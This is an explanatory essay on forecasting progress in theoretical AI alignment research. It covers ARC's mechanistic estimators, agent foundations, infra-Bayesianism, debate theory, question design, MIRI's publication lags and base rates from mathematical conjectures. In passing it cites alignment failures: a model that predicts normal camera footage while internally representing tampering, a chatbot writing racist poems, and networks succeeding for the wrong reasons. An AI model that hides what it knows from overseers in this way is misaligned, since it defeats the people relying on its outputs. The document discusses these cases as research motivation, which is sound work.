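# Forecasting progress in theoretical AI alignment research

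## What theoretical alignment research is and what it produces

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. This is hard because training rewards behaviour that people can observe and judge, and a system may learn to produce that behaviour for reasons that lead it to behave differently when conditions change. Theoretical alignment research studies the problem using definitions and proofs, much as theoretical computer science studies computation. Forecasting its progress means estimating when it will produce results and which problems it will solve.

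Most alignment work is experimental. Researchers train a model, test it, find something they dislike and change the training. But what they find in one setting may not hold in another. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, gave an example in a 2026 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Around 2022 he worked at DeepMind on a chatbot called Sparrow, which the team had trained to answer factual questions without saying racist things. When they also trained it to write poetry, it stayed polite on factual questions but readily wrote racist poems. Experiments are also limited to existing models, while many alignment researchers worry most about systems that far exceed human ability in every area. Irving says theorists can instead write down a mathematical model of such a system and work out whether a given method of oversight would hold up in it. The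 model may leave out something important. Resolution acknowledges that its proofs will concern toy settings and that further experiments could always add confidence.

One product of theoretical work is a definition that turns a worry into something researchers can prove things about. Finding one can be the hardest part. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in Berkeley, have long hoped to detect when a neural network performs well "for the wrong reasons". Michael Winer of ARC admits in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that nobody has yet turned this hope into a well-defined conjecture.

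A theorem establishes what follows from the definitions in every case they cover. In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy (2026) studied a learner that makes a series of predictions, each of which may include several answers. Kosoy proved that, up to logarithmic factors, the learner's mistakes over N rounds follow one of three patterns for any class of hypotheses: they stay below a fixed number, grow like √N (on the order of 100 mistakes over 10,000 rounds), or grow in proportion to N. Experiments might have suggested these three patterns, but they could not have ruled out a fourth.

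Other results are negative. A counterexample describes a case in which a proposed method fails. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, retells one of ARC's, in which developers train a model to predict security-camera footage to prevent bank robberies, and a burglar tampers with the camera. The model may predict normal-looking footage even though it represents the tampering internally. An impossibility result rules out a whole family of methods. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble any program so that no efficient observer learns more from the code than from its inputs and outputs. Winer points out that if someone hid an algorithm in a network's weights this way, inspecting the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch the network during training and record structure as it forms.

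### The main programmes

A research programme here means a sustained line of work by one or more people on a connected set of problems, with shared assumptions and methods. The theoretical programmes are small. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that more than 500 full-time staff do the routine work of adjusting models' outputs at AI companies, while ten or fewer work on most of the theoretical lines it covers. Its compilers spent about two hours on each entry, so the figures are rough.

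**Agent foundations** developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, and concerns the mathematics of idealised reasoning, decision and self-reference. One of its questions is how an agent that rewrites its own code could be confident that the new version will keep the old goals. Its best-known product is logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The programme is no longer based at a single institution. In a comment on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, a reader wishes the "new Agent Foundations team" well as a group separate from MIRI, and the MIRI Updates page now carries mostly policy and communication work. Arb Research lists eight people in the area, including Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat and Alex Altair, but does not estimate the number of full-time staff.

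**ARC** looks for mechanistic explanations of neural networks, which derive a network's behaviour from its internal structure. Its programme began with the camera problem. In 2025 it took on a more concrete aim, which *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) describes as outperforming random sampling. Sampling means running the network on many inputs and averaging the outputs. It works badly for rare events. If a network does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a million test runs will almost certainly miss it. ARC wants a mechanistic estimator instead, a procedure that predicts behaviour from structure without assuming that unseen cases resemble sampled ones.

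Winer illustrates the difference with number theory. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. A sampler adds up the scores of m numbers and divides by m. The mechanistic estimator presumes that the scores behave like unrelated coin flips, so it counts every unchecked number as zero and divides the same sum by 2³⁰. If the scores of 10,000 checked numbers add up to 100, the sampler's estimate is 0.01 and the mechanistic estimate is about one ten-millionth. If the presumption is false, the mechanistic estimate could be terrible. ARC is betting that any such failure has an explanation that one can feed back into the estimator.

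*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, May 2026) reported a success of this kind. For wide networks of a simple type with random weights, a method from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) estimates the average output more accurately than sampling does, without running the network. It carries statistical summaries of the inputs forward from layer to layer. Hilton compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to handle trained networks, the ones that matter for safety, and Hilton expects that to be much harder. ARC's team page lists five full-time researchers. An earlier job advertisement, *Researcher (expression of interest)*, listed five permanent staff and up to four temporary ones, so the permanent group has hardly grown, though Paul Christiano, who returned as executive director in 2026, expects rapid hiring.

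**The learning-theoretic agenda**, led by Vanessa Kosoy, aims at a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and AI systems. Such a theory would make it possible to define alignment between two agents and prove that a training method achieves it. Classical learning theory usually assumes that the truth is among the learner's hypotheses, which fails when the world contains other agents as complicated as the learner. Infra-Bayesianism addresses this by having the learner hold a set of probability distributions instead of one, and pick the action with the best worst case across the set. Typical results are regret bounds, which limit how much reward a learner loses compared with the best available strategy. *Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory* (2025) reported bounds that improved on the state of the art in two special cases, but did not consider how much computation the method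 needs. The algorithm behind the result uses work from MIRI's programme, forming its beliefs in much the same way as logical induction.

This group is tiny. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated funding appeal by Kosoy, describes a team of two, Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who had spent about $400,000 in the past year and wanted to hire a third researcher. The appeal raised nothing on the site where it appeared. Arb Research estimated that the group had three full-time staff in 2025. ALTER (2026), an Israeli non-profit that helps with the group's administration, reports that it has money until roughly the end of 2027.

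**The complexity theory of AI debate** goes back to a 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge and training rewards the one the judge finds more truthful and useful. If lies are harder to defend than truths, honesty should be the winning strategy, even on questions the judge could not settle alone. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how one might build a formal argument for a system's safety on this idea. Researchers need complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, to show when honesty should win. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, asks on its Alignment Project site under what conditions such schemes have good equilibria, when they are provably impossible, and how one can bound their error.

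The main obstacle emerged in an experiment with people. Irving told 80,000 Hours that Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, had human debaters argue about physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. Barnes fixed several flaws in the rules but could not stop debaters from winning with a long, plausible argument containing an error that neither side could locate. Theorists have since proposed several new sets of rules, including doubly-efficient debate (2023) and prover-estimator debate (2025), but Irving thinks there is still no good solution.

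Debate theory is now the exception in size. In 2025, Arb Research counted five to ten full-time staff working on asymptotic guarantees, UK AISI's research into proofs that a safety method would work given enough data and training. In June 2026, members of that team left to found Resolution with Timaeus, a non-profit that applies a branch of learning theory to neural networks. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The grant will also fund work on subjects other than debate.

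### Why the pace matters

Resolution's grant equals 400 years of spending by CORAL, Kosoy's group, at the rate in Kosoy's appeal. Anyone allocating money on this scale relies on a forecast, written or not, of what each programme will deliver. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that commitments to AI safety rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected for 2026. Even so, UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports over 800 applications for the 60 awards. Directors also need a forecast when they hire, because a programme may have stopped producing results by the time a new theorist becomes productive.

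Theoretical alignment research may also have a deadline. Resolution's founders think superintelligence could arrive within a few years, and they are not confident that their research will be ready by then, even with heavy use of AI. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) gives a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, in which case the world would probably have months or years to find a replacement.

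Not everyone agrees that the theory is needed. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (early 2026). In the same article Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, objects that the field is still working "on easy mode" because its models are not really superhuman. Even so, Anthropic's interpretability team, which once aimed mainly at a full understanding of neural networks, now gives more weight to work likely to be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). A theorem that arrives in ten years is very useful if Leike's worry is right and the transition is slow, but of little use if the transition is fast.

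### Four forecasting terms

Suppose a family wants to know how long its house will take to sell. It finds 20 similar houses that went on the market in the same town. These are its *reference class*, the past cases it treats as comparable. Five of them sold in their first month. Another three were unsold but had been on the market for only a month when the family looked, so the family can't tell whether they would sell in their second. These three are *censored cases*, which are unresolved when the data end and have only a minimum waiting time on record. Of the remaining 12 houses, three sold in their second month.

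The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Here it is 5 out of 20 in the first month and 3 out of 12 in the second, or 25% each time. The *base rate* is how often the event happened in comparable cases. These hazard rates give a base rate of 1 − 0.75 × 0.75, or about 44%, for a sale within two months. If the family had counted the three censored houses as failures, it would have got 8 out of 20, or 40%. If it had left them out, it would have got 8 out of 17, or 47%. The error is small with only three censored cases, but it can outweigh all others for hard research problems, many of which are still open when the forecaster looks. A neighbour might also pick a different 20 houses and get a different answer, and the calculation would not show which set is better.

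### Three questions that need separate forecasts

People who ask how fast a programme is moving may want to know when its next result will come, when it will solve a particular named problem, or whether it will succeed as a whole. The answers can differ widely, as they do for ARC. Its next result could be a mechanistic estimator for one more type of network. Winer describes that work as easy to divide among many people and says researchers learn something new from each type. An example of a named problem is beating sampling on trained networks in general. That requires a way to find the structure that training has put into a network and pass it to the estimator, and Winer writes that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of this. To succeed as a whole, the programme also needs, among other things, a way to handle real-world data and a mathematical statement of what the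 AI should be aligned to. Christiano puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

A steady run of papers is therefore weak evidence that a programme will reach its goal, and a 10% chance of final success is no reason to expect few papers in a given year. The questions also need different reference classes. The natural one for the next result is the programme's own publication record. For a named problem, it is other open problems of similar difficulty, and for the programme as a whole, it is earlier research programmes with comparable ambitions, of which there are few.

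## Deciding what counts as a result and when it has appeared

All three kinds of forecast need a written question that somebody can later answer yes or no. "Will this programme make progress?" does not qualify, because two well-informed people could look at the same year of work and give opposite answers. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, the rules of a large forecasting site, recommend a test that they credit to Phil Tetlock, who studies forecasting. A question needs more work if a clairvoyant who could see the future still would not know how to answer it. Once a question passes, anyone can score the forecast, commonly by squaring the gap between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower scores are better, and a 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not.

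A question can list many conditions and still be unclear. *Will ARC's Heuristic Arguments research substantially advance AI alignment before 2027?*, a question on the play-money betting site Manifold, resolves yes if ARC's theory succeeds and a large AI lab says it is central to some part of the lab's research. It resolves no if the theory succeeds mathematically but people do not consider it directly applicable or central to alignment. These conditions could both hold if a lab used the theory for something unrelated to alignment. A public statement by ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, that the research substantially advanced alignment would also be enough for a yes. The question's creator recognised that the outcome would be partly subjective and promised not to bet.

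### The stages of a result

A theoretical result usually begins as an idea and becomes a proof that only a few colleagues have seen. It may then appear in a forum post, a preprint (a paper posted online before peer review) and a peer-reviewed paper, and other people may eventually use it. Years can separate these stages, so the forecaster has to choose which one counts as the result appearing.

One example is a theorem by Andrew Critch, then a researcher at MIRI, that extends Löb's theorem. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for some statement P can also prove P. This has an odd consequence for the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting. Suppose both players are copies of FairBot, a program that reads its opponent's source code and cooperates only if it finds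 a proof that the opponent will cooperate. Let P be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If P is provable, FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, which makes P true. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable, so both copies find the proof and cooperate.

That argument assumes that FairBot can search through proofs of any length. According to MIRI's *New paper on bounded Löb and robust cooperation of bounded agents*, some readers of earlier work had doubted whether such results would hold on real computers. Critch proved that FairBot still cooperates with itself when it searches only proofs up to length k, provided k is large enough.

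| Stage | What a judge can check | Critch's theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Usually nothing | No public date |
| Private proof | The word of the researcher or employer | 2015 |
| Blog or forum post | The date on the page, if there is one | Undated |
| Preprint | The date of the first version | February 2016 |
| Peer-reviewed paper | The journal's online date | 2 April 2019 |
| Use by others | Later work that relies on the theorem | Three citing works on one copy of the journal's page |

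The date of the private proof comes from Malo Bourgon's (2016) review of MIRI's year, which lists the theorem among the research of 2015. In an undated blog post, *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch linked to a write-up and said he expected to try to publish it within the coming year. The preprint, Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), had gone through five versions by August 2016. By January 2017, Critch was using his slides, *Agent Foundations* (2017), to present the theorem as a highlight of MIRI's past two years. The journal version, Critch's *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (2019), came out more than three years after the preprint and under a different title, so a judge searching for the old title could have missed it. MIRI's newsletter did not mention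 the journal paper until December 2020.

Suppose a forecaster expects a comparable proof in June 2027 and allows six months for writing it up. The preprint would appear in December 2027. If the journal took as long as Critch's did, the peer-reviewed paper would appear around February 2031. A funder who has to decide in 2029 and asks whether the result will have appeared by then would get a yes if preprints count and a no if peer review is required.

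Waiting for peer review does give some protection against errors. In July 2016, Stevens (2016) accepted in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem* that Critch's theorem might be true but questioned its application to the prisoner's dilemma. The theorem guarantees cooperation once k passes some threshold. Stevens argued that the axioms of arithmetic cannot rule out "non-standard" numbers, which are larger than every ordinary number. If the threshold were one of those, no real program could search far enough. The journal version of Critch's paper still has cooperation as one of its two main theorems, but a judge that summer would have faced an open dispute.

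Relying on an outside body also carries a risk. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a question about whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. It did, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came, so the official answer was no. Similarly, a question that requires journal publication could resolve as no because the paper is still under review, even if every specialist accepts the theorem. For most forecasts, it is better to count a result when the first manuscript becomes public, since that date is easy to check and the judge can ask experts whether the proof is correct.

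### Publication lag at MIRI

Critch's theorem was not unusual. Bourgon sorted MIRI's papers by when the researchers did the work, which makes it possible to count how much of a year's research came out that same year. The counts below cover the review's five technical areas and leave out a miscellaneous group of papers, mostly on forecasting and strategy.

| Area | Older work published in 2015 | 2015 work published in 2015 | 2015 work published later or not at all |
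|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalised induction (reasoning about unproved mathematics, and about a world that contains the reasoner) | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Decision theory | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Vingean reflection (trusting a smarter successor) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Error tolerance (accepting correction) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Value specification (stating what people want) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 2 | 12 |

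MIRI's researchers published nine papers in 2015, but seven of them reported older work. Only two (14%) of the 14 results the researchers obtained in 2015 appeared that year. The papers published in 2015 are therefore mostly a guide to research done in 2014.

These figures depend on what Bourgon counted as publication. Three of the seven older papers were MIRI's own technical reports, which no outside editor had to accept. But Bourgon put "Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test" in the later group, even though its preprint dates from October 2015. Counting the preprint would raise the share that appeared within the year to three of 14, or 21%. MIRI's researchers and collaborators also wrote 139 posts on a research forum that year. A forecaster who counted only papers, and not these posts, would have seen little of the new work.

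Bourgon did not record when each proof was finished, so the review gives a share rather than an average delay. Four of the 12 results in the last column had no formal publication when the review appeared. These cases are censored, and leaving them out would make publication look faster than it was. One was Vanessa Kosoy's work on "optimal estimators", a theory of how to approximate answers that would take too much computation to find exactly. A revised version did not reach a journal until 2020 (MIRI, 2020). Philosophy journals can be slow too. MIRI presented a decision theory paper, "Cheating Death in Damascus", at a workshop in 2017, and a journal accepted a lightly edited version two years later (MIRI, 2019).

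### When an institute stops publishing by default

In November 2018 MIRI adopted a policy under which many results might never be published. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, called it "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific expected benefit to safety.

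Soares gave several reasons for keeping MIRI's research private. MIRI was in a hurry, and explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time from research. An insight about alignment might also help people build more capable AI, and it could take years to find out whether it did. Researchers who worried about this avoided whole lines of thought, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where they knew nobody would share their ideas. Soares expected substantial drawbacks, including less feedback from outside scientists and more trouble attracting donors, who would have less work to judge.

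The policy changes what a count of papers measures. Before 2018, the number of papers depended on how many results MIRI found and how long it took to write them up. Afterwards, it also depended on which results MIRI chose to release. A forecaster can't correct for this by multiplying by a constant, because the choice depended on what the results were about. In the announcement, for example, Soares reported having solved the original version of the "tiling agents" problem, which concerns how an agent can trust the successors it builds, and promised a paper soon, "or, at least, eventually". MIRI called the paper forthcoming in its 2018 fundraiser but did not list it in its updates for 2019 and 2020.

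The public record could also make a research programme look more successful than it was. In 2020 MIRI presented two new mathematical frameworks and more than a dozen other write-ups, but it warned that its public work was unrepresentative, and Soares reported that the private project MIRI's leaders had been most excited about had "largely failed". MIRI's papers from before and after the policy therefore belong in separate series. A question about a secretive programme should specify that only public results count, and the forecast should include the chance of release. If a programme has a 40% chance of finding a result by the deadline, and a 50% chance of publishing it in time if it does, the chance of a yes is 20%.

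### Setting the bar for significance

Even with a clear date, the forecaster still has to keep trivial results from counting. Requiring a certain number of papers does not prevent this, because researchers whose funding depends on a count have an incentive to split their work. Critch's journal article, for example, contains two theorems that could have become two papers. *Best practices for question writing* lists "trivial pathways" and badly designed incentives among the ways that questions fail. A count can also fail to reflect what the researchers themselves consider important. MIRI's 2015 work on error tolerance led to two papers and its work on decision theory to one, but Bourgon rated progress on error tolerance as "limited" and on decision theory as "modest".

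Labels such as "modest" and "sizable" are quick to assign and can reflect a useful idea that has not become a paper, but MIRI did not define them. Bourgon reports that the institute expected modest progress on logical uncertainty and made "sizable" progress, but an outsider cannot tell where one ends and the other begins. The institute also judged its own work. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) announced that Scott Garrabrant, one of the institute's researchers, was taking over the predictions from Soares, so they stayed within the institute. A forecaster who wants to use labels can tie them to examples in advance. "Modest" might mean a result comparable to Critch's theorem, and "sizable" one comparable to logical induction.

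**An expert panel** lets people other than the researchers judge the work. In 2016 the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, organised an unusually thorough review of five results submitted by MIRI. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed the papers, and a programme officer spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. The funder concluded that the work was comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years.

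In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), two reviewers disagreed about a paper on proof-checking software that reasons about itself. An outside reviewer called it "an important milestone", while an internal reviewer thought it less promising than usual for safety research. The disagreement came partly from the question they were asked. The outside reviewer was considering progress in formal logic, while the internal one doubted that future AI systems would reason by proving theorems.

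The timing of the review also mattered. Reviewers saw little importance in two papers on logical uncertainty, but MIRI (2016) replied that these had led directly to logical induction. The outside academics could not assess that result because MIRI had not written it up and had asked the funder to keep it confidential. A year later, a very positive review of logical induction by one respected machine learning researcher helped persuade the funder to give $3.75 million over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017). The funder remained sceptical of the research's value. If one reviewer can shift a verdict this much, whoever picks the panel can easily manipulate the outcome. The forecaster should name the panel members, the papers they will read and the exact question they will answer before anyone makes a forecast.

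**Later use** is harder to fake than a good review. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* applies this test to funding proposals by naming who must use the work and how. For Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI models, a leading AI lab or a government safety institute would have to document using those tools in an official model evaluation, and passing citations would not count. The same rule would help with theory, where colleagues can easily cite each other as a courtesy. A citation count may also cover only one version of a paper. The three citing works on the copy of Critch's journal page, for example, may not include works that cited the preprint. The main drawback is delay, because other people need time to learn a theorem before they can build on it. Forecasters must also decide whether use by the same team counts. If it does, MIRI's two papers on logical uncertainty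 qualified within months.

**A named open problem** gives the forecaster a target that existed before the forecast. In 2022 ARC's researchers asked whether there is a "heuristic estimator" that captures sound uses of the presumption of independence without also accepting bad arguments. To presume independence is to treat quantities as unrelated until someone finds a connection. Manifold's question *Will the problem of heuristic arguments still be an open problem* had a deadline at the start of 2026. Christiano, Mark Xu or other researchers familiar with the work would judge it, and its author would cancel it if the judges disagreed too much. In January 2026 Jacob Hilton of ARC confirmed that the problem was still unsolved, and the question resolved yes.

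Traders had meanwhile found two gaps. One commenter raised the possibility of a partial solution, and would have called the problem open if an estimator worked only for finite objects, but tentatively solved if it handled statements about infinitely many cases and ran too slowly to be useful. Another asked what would happen if Christiano gave up on the approach, and a third replied that an abandoned problem is still open. This matters because research programmes change direction. For example, ARC's later success in beating sampling on random networks could not affect the answer to a question about the older problem. Researchers could also exploit the test by naming problems they have nearly solved.

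For most forecasts, a named problem with an independent panel is the best combination, since the problem limits what the panel can argue about. Choosing the judges still involves a trade-off. Metaculus does not let authors resolve their own questions. But in the discussion of *How to make prediction markets useful for alignment work*, one participant offered to judge in four years whether a given approach had produced important results, after asking respected researchers. That is less independent, but it suits someone who wants to know what they will later wish they had worked on. Geodesic's *AI Safety Research Futarchy* (2025) announced that the startup would use prediction markets to help choose research projects, so a badly written question could now determine what people work on.

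### A poor question rewritten

A funder interested in ARC might begin with "Will ARC make substantial progress on understanding neural networks in the next two years?" This leaves open what progress means, who decides and whether an unpublished proof counts. A better version uses the problem that ARC has yet to solve, beating sampling on trained networks:

> By the end of 31 December 2028 (UTC), will anyone have posted a public manuscript describing a mechanistic estimator that beats random sampling on trained neural networks? The date of the first public version counts. The networks must have at least two hidden layers and reach 90% accuracy on a task where guessing gives 50% or less. For at least 20 separately trained networks, the estimator must predict the average output over a stated distribution of inputs. Its mean squared error must be at most half that of sampling with the same amount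 of computation, including any computation the estimator uses during training. A method that works only for random weights or a single hidden layer does not count, nor does a private proof or a proof that the task is impossible. Three researchers in statistics or learning theory will decide by majority vote before 31 March 2029. The forecaster will name them and two reserves before the first forecast, and none may work for ARC or receive money from it. If they find an error that is still uncorrected when they vote, the answer is no. If ARC abandons the problem, the question stays open until the deadline, because anyone may solve it.

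Without the accuracy requirement, someone could meet the criteria trivially by training a random network for a single step, which would leave its weights almost unchanged, and reusing the method that already works for random networks. The funder may still care about partial results that this wording excludes, such as an impossibility proof or a method for trained networks with one hidden layer. Each can have its own question, with the same deadline and judges.

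## Taking a base rate from open problems in mathematics

To estimate whether an open problem will be solved by a deadline, a forecaster needs a starting probability. Theoretical alignment has few named problems, and most are too recent to show how long such problems take to solve. Mathematics has hundreds, many with a known date of origin, and its researchers also work by definition and proof. Bergal (2020), in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, suggests using these problems to set a base rate. If open theoretical problems in AI resemble mathematical ones, the time mathematicians have needed is a reasonable first guess.

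### The half-life of a conjecture

A conjecture is a mathematical statement that somebody has proposed as true but nobody has proved or refuted. In 2014 AI Impacts, the research group behind Bergal's study, collected conjectures that Wikipedia mentioned. It recorded when each one was proposed and, if it had been resolved, when that happened. In 2020 the group rechecked the list and marked any conjecture whose status had changed.

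AI Impacts wanted to estimate what share of conjectures remain unsolved at each age. Conjectures still open in 2020 are censored cases, so AI Impacts used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which counts each case only for as long as it was observed. For each age at which a conjecture was solved, the estimator calculates what share of the conjectures that had reached that age unsolved stayed open. Multiplying these shares cumulatively gives the survival curve.

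Suppose mathematicians have solved three of six conjectures, after 20, 50 and 80 years. The other three are still open after 30, 60 and 100 years.

| Age at which a solution occurred | Conjectures observed to that age | Share of them that stayed open | Estimated share of all conjectures still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 6 | 5/6 | 83% |
| 50 years | 4 | 3/4 | 63% |
| 80 years | 2 | 1/2 | 31% |

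The conjecture that has been open for 30 years counts in the first row but not in the second, because nobody knows whether it will still be open at 50. The curve first drops below 50% at 80 years, so the estimated half-life is 80 years. The median wait for the three solved conjectures alone is 50 years. The last row is unreliable because it uses only two conjectures, and the far end of a real survival curve is often just as unreliable.

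An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years closely fits the AI Impacts data, and Bergal summarises this as about 100 years. Under an exponential curve, the hazard rate stays the same however old the conjecture is. With a half-life of 100 years, the yearly hazard h satisfies (1 − h)¹⁰⁰ = 1/2, so h is about 0.7%. The chance of a solution within ten years is 1 − 2^(−10/100), or about 7%. The rounding makes little difference, since a half-life of 117 years would give 6%.

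### Why the half-life may mislead

Hisano and Sornette (2012) tried much the same thing eight years before Bergal, in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, and ended up doubtful. They began with about 160 conjectures from a Wikipedia list and dropped 16 because they could not find exact dates. Mathematicians had proved or refuted 60 of the other 144 by January 2012. The simplest model that fitted the data had a hazard rate of 1% a year, which means an average wait of 100 years.

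Under a constant hazard, an open problem's half-life is only about 69% of the average wait for a solution, because a few very long waits pull the average up. Hisano and Sornette's rate, which gives an average wait of 100 years, therefore implies a half-life of 69 years and a 10% chance of a solution within ten years. Bergal's rounded half-life of 100 years implies an average wait of 144 years. Confusing the two measures changes the ten-year chance by about three percentage points.

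Hisano and Sornette worried mainly that mathematics has changed too much for one rate to describe it. They found that the number of new conjectures had grown by about 2% a year, roughly in line with the world's population. If the number of mathematicians grew at a similar pace, few people were available to work on a conjecture from 1850 in its first decades, and a year of waiting then represented less work than a year does now. The growth also skews the data toward recent conjectures. At 2% a year, half of all conjectures are less than 35 years old, so few are old enough to have shown a long wait. The shape of the survival curve therefore depends partly on when people posed the conjectures, as well as on how hard they were.

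The data were also too sparse to identify the right model. Hisano and Sornette tried four families of curves and found that none fitted significantly better than the others, so they chose the exponential for its simplicity. But the alternatives imply different odds for old problems. Under a lognormal curve, for example, the hazard rate eventually falls with age, so a conjecture that has been open for two centuries is much less likely to be solved in a given year than the exponential suggests.

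Their paper responded to a December 2010 forecast in *New Scientist*, in which Arbesman and Courtland used the waiting times of 18 solved problems to estimate a roughly 50% chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024. The problem, which Stephen Cook stated precisely in 1971, is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Readers objected that the sample contained only solved problems, which makes waits look too short, as in the example with six conjectures. Hisano and Sornette's own estimate was 41%. P versus NP was still open in late November 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026).

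One failed forecast at 50% is weak evidence against a method. The arithmetic behind the 41% is more informative. A hazard of 1% a year gives this figure for the 53 years from 1971 to 2024, but by 2012, 41 of those years had already passed without a solution. Under a constant hazard, past years don't affect the chance of a future solution, so the chance for the remaining 12 years was only 11%. Hisano and Sornette say they also allowed for the growing number of mathematicians, which would raise that figure. Still, a forecast of the chance of a solution by a deadline must count only the years after the forecast is made.

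### Laplace's rule

Under a constant hazard rate, a problem open for 300 years is as likely to be solved next year as one posed last week. Laplace's rule of succession avoids this odd result by treating each year without a solution as evidence that the problem is hard.

The rule treats each year as a trial that either produces a solution or does not, with the same unknown chance p every time. At the start, every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The average of (1 − p)ⁿ over all these values, which is the chance that a conjecture stays open for n years, equals 1/(n + 1). The chance that it stays open for n + k years is likewise 1/(n + k + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that a conjecture already open for n years will last another k:

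(n + 1) / (n + k + 1)

The chance of a solution within those k years is whatever is left over:

k / (n + k + 1)

For a conjecture that has been open for 50 years, the chance of a solution in the next ten is 10/61, or 16%.

| Years open so far | Ten-year chance by Laplace's rule | Ten-year chance at a 100-year half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71% | 7% |
| 20 | 32% | 7% |
| 50 | 16% | 7% |
| 138 | 7% | 7% |
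| 350 | 3% | 7% |

The two methods agree only for conjectures about 138 years old. In their blog post *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* (2019), Richard Lipton and Kenneth Regan found a similar conflict. They start from the idea that something encountered at a random moment in its life has a 75% chance of lasting at least another third of its present age. An 87-year-old conjecture would therefore have a 75% chance of staying open for at least 29 more years. Laplace's rule gives almost the same probability. Hisano and Sornette's constant rate gives a slightly lower one, and the gap widens as a conjecture ages. Lipton and Regan conclude that at least one of the two arguments must be wrong, and note that the constant rate is at least based on data.

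They also show how easily the assumption of a random moment fails, since people who work in a field tend to hear of its problems early. Lipton heard about P versus NP within months of Cook's paper. If that had been a random moment in the problem's life, the problem would almost certainly have been solved within a few years, but it is still open more than half a century later.

Alignment researchers face this difficulty all the time because their problems are young. For example, ARC's question about a heuristic estimator was still open after about three years. Laplace's rule would then have given it a 71% chance of being solved within the next ten years, while a 100-year half-life would have given it 7%. The higher figure comes almost entirely from the rule's starting assumption that every new conjecture has a 50% chance of being solved in its first year, which few mathematicians would accept.

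The rule also doesn't specify how long a trial lasts, which makes it nearly meaningless for new problems, though still usable for old ones. For a new conjecture, the chance of a solution in the first year is 50% with yearly trials, 92% with monthly trials and 99.7% with daily ones. For a 20-year-old conjecture, the chance in the next year is 4.5% with yearly trials and 4.7% with monthly ones.

One fix is to add imaginary years of failure, known as pseudo-counts. Adding 30 makes ARC's three-year-old problem count as 33 years old and lowers its chance of being solved within ten years from 71% to 23%. The forecaster chooses how many years to add by judging how hard the problem is, and stating the number lets other people dispute that judgement.

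### Testing the rule on Wikipedia's list

The forecaster Nuño Sempere set up a test that uses many conjectures at once. *Math conjectures and their probabilities of survival* (Sempere, 2022) starts from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems as of 1 November 2022 and gives each problem's chance of being solved by 2027 and by 2032. Sempere's *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace’s rule of succession performs* describes the method. The dataset has 206 conjectures, some with approximate dates. Sempere left out problems without a substantial Wikipedia entry, as well as many conjectures about prime numbers, most of which had only short entries.

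The table compares Sempere's predictions with the number of solutions that each constant hazard would produce on average among 206 conjectures.

| Period | Laplace's rule, 90% range | Average at a 100-year half-life | Average at Hisano and Sornette's 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 6 to 16 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 years | 11 to 24 | 7 | 10 |
| 10 years | 23 to 40 | 14 | 20 |

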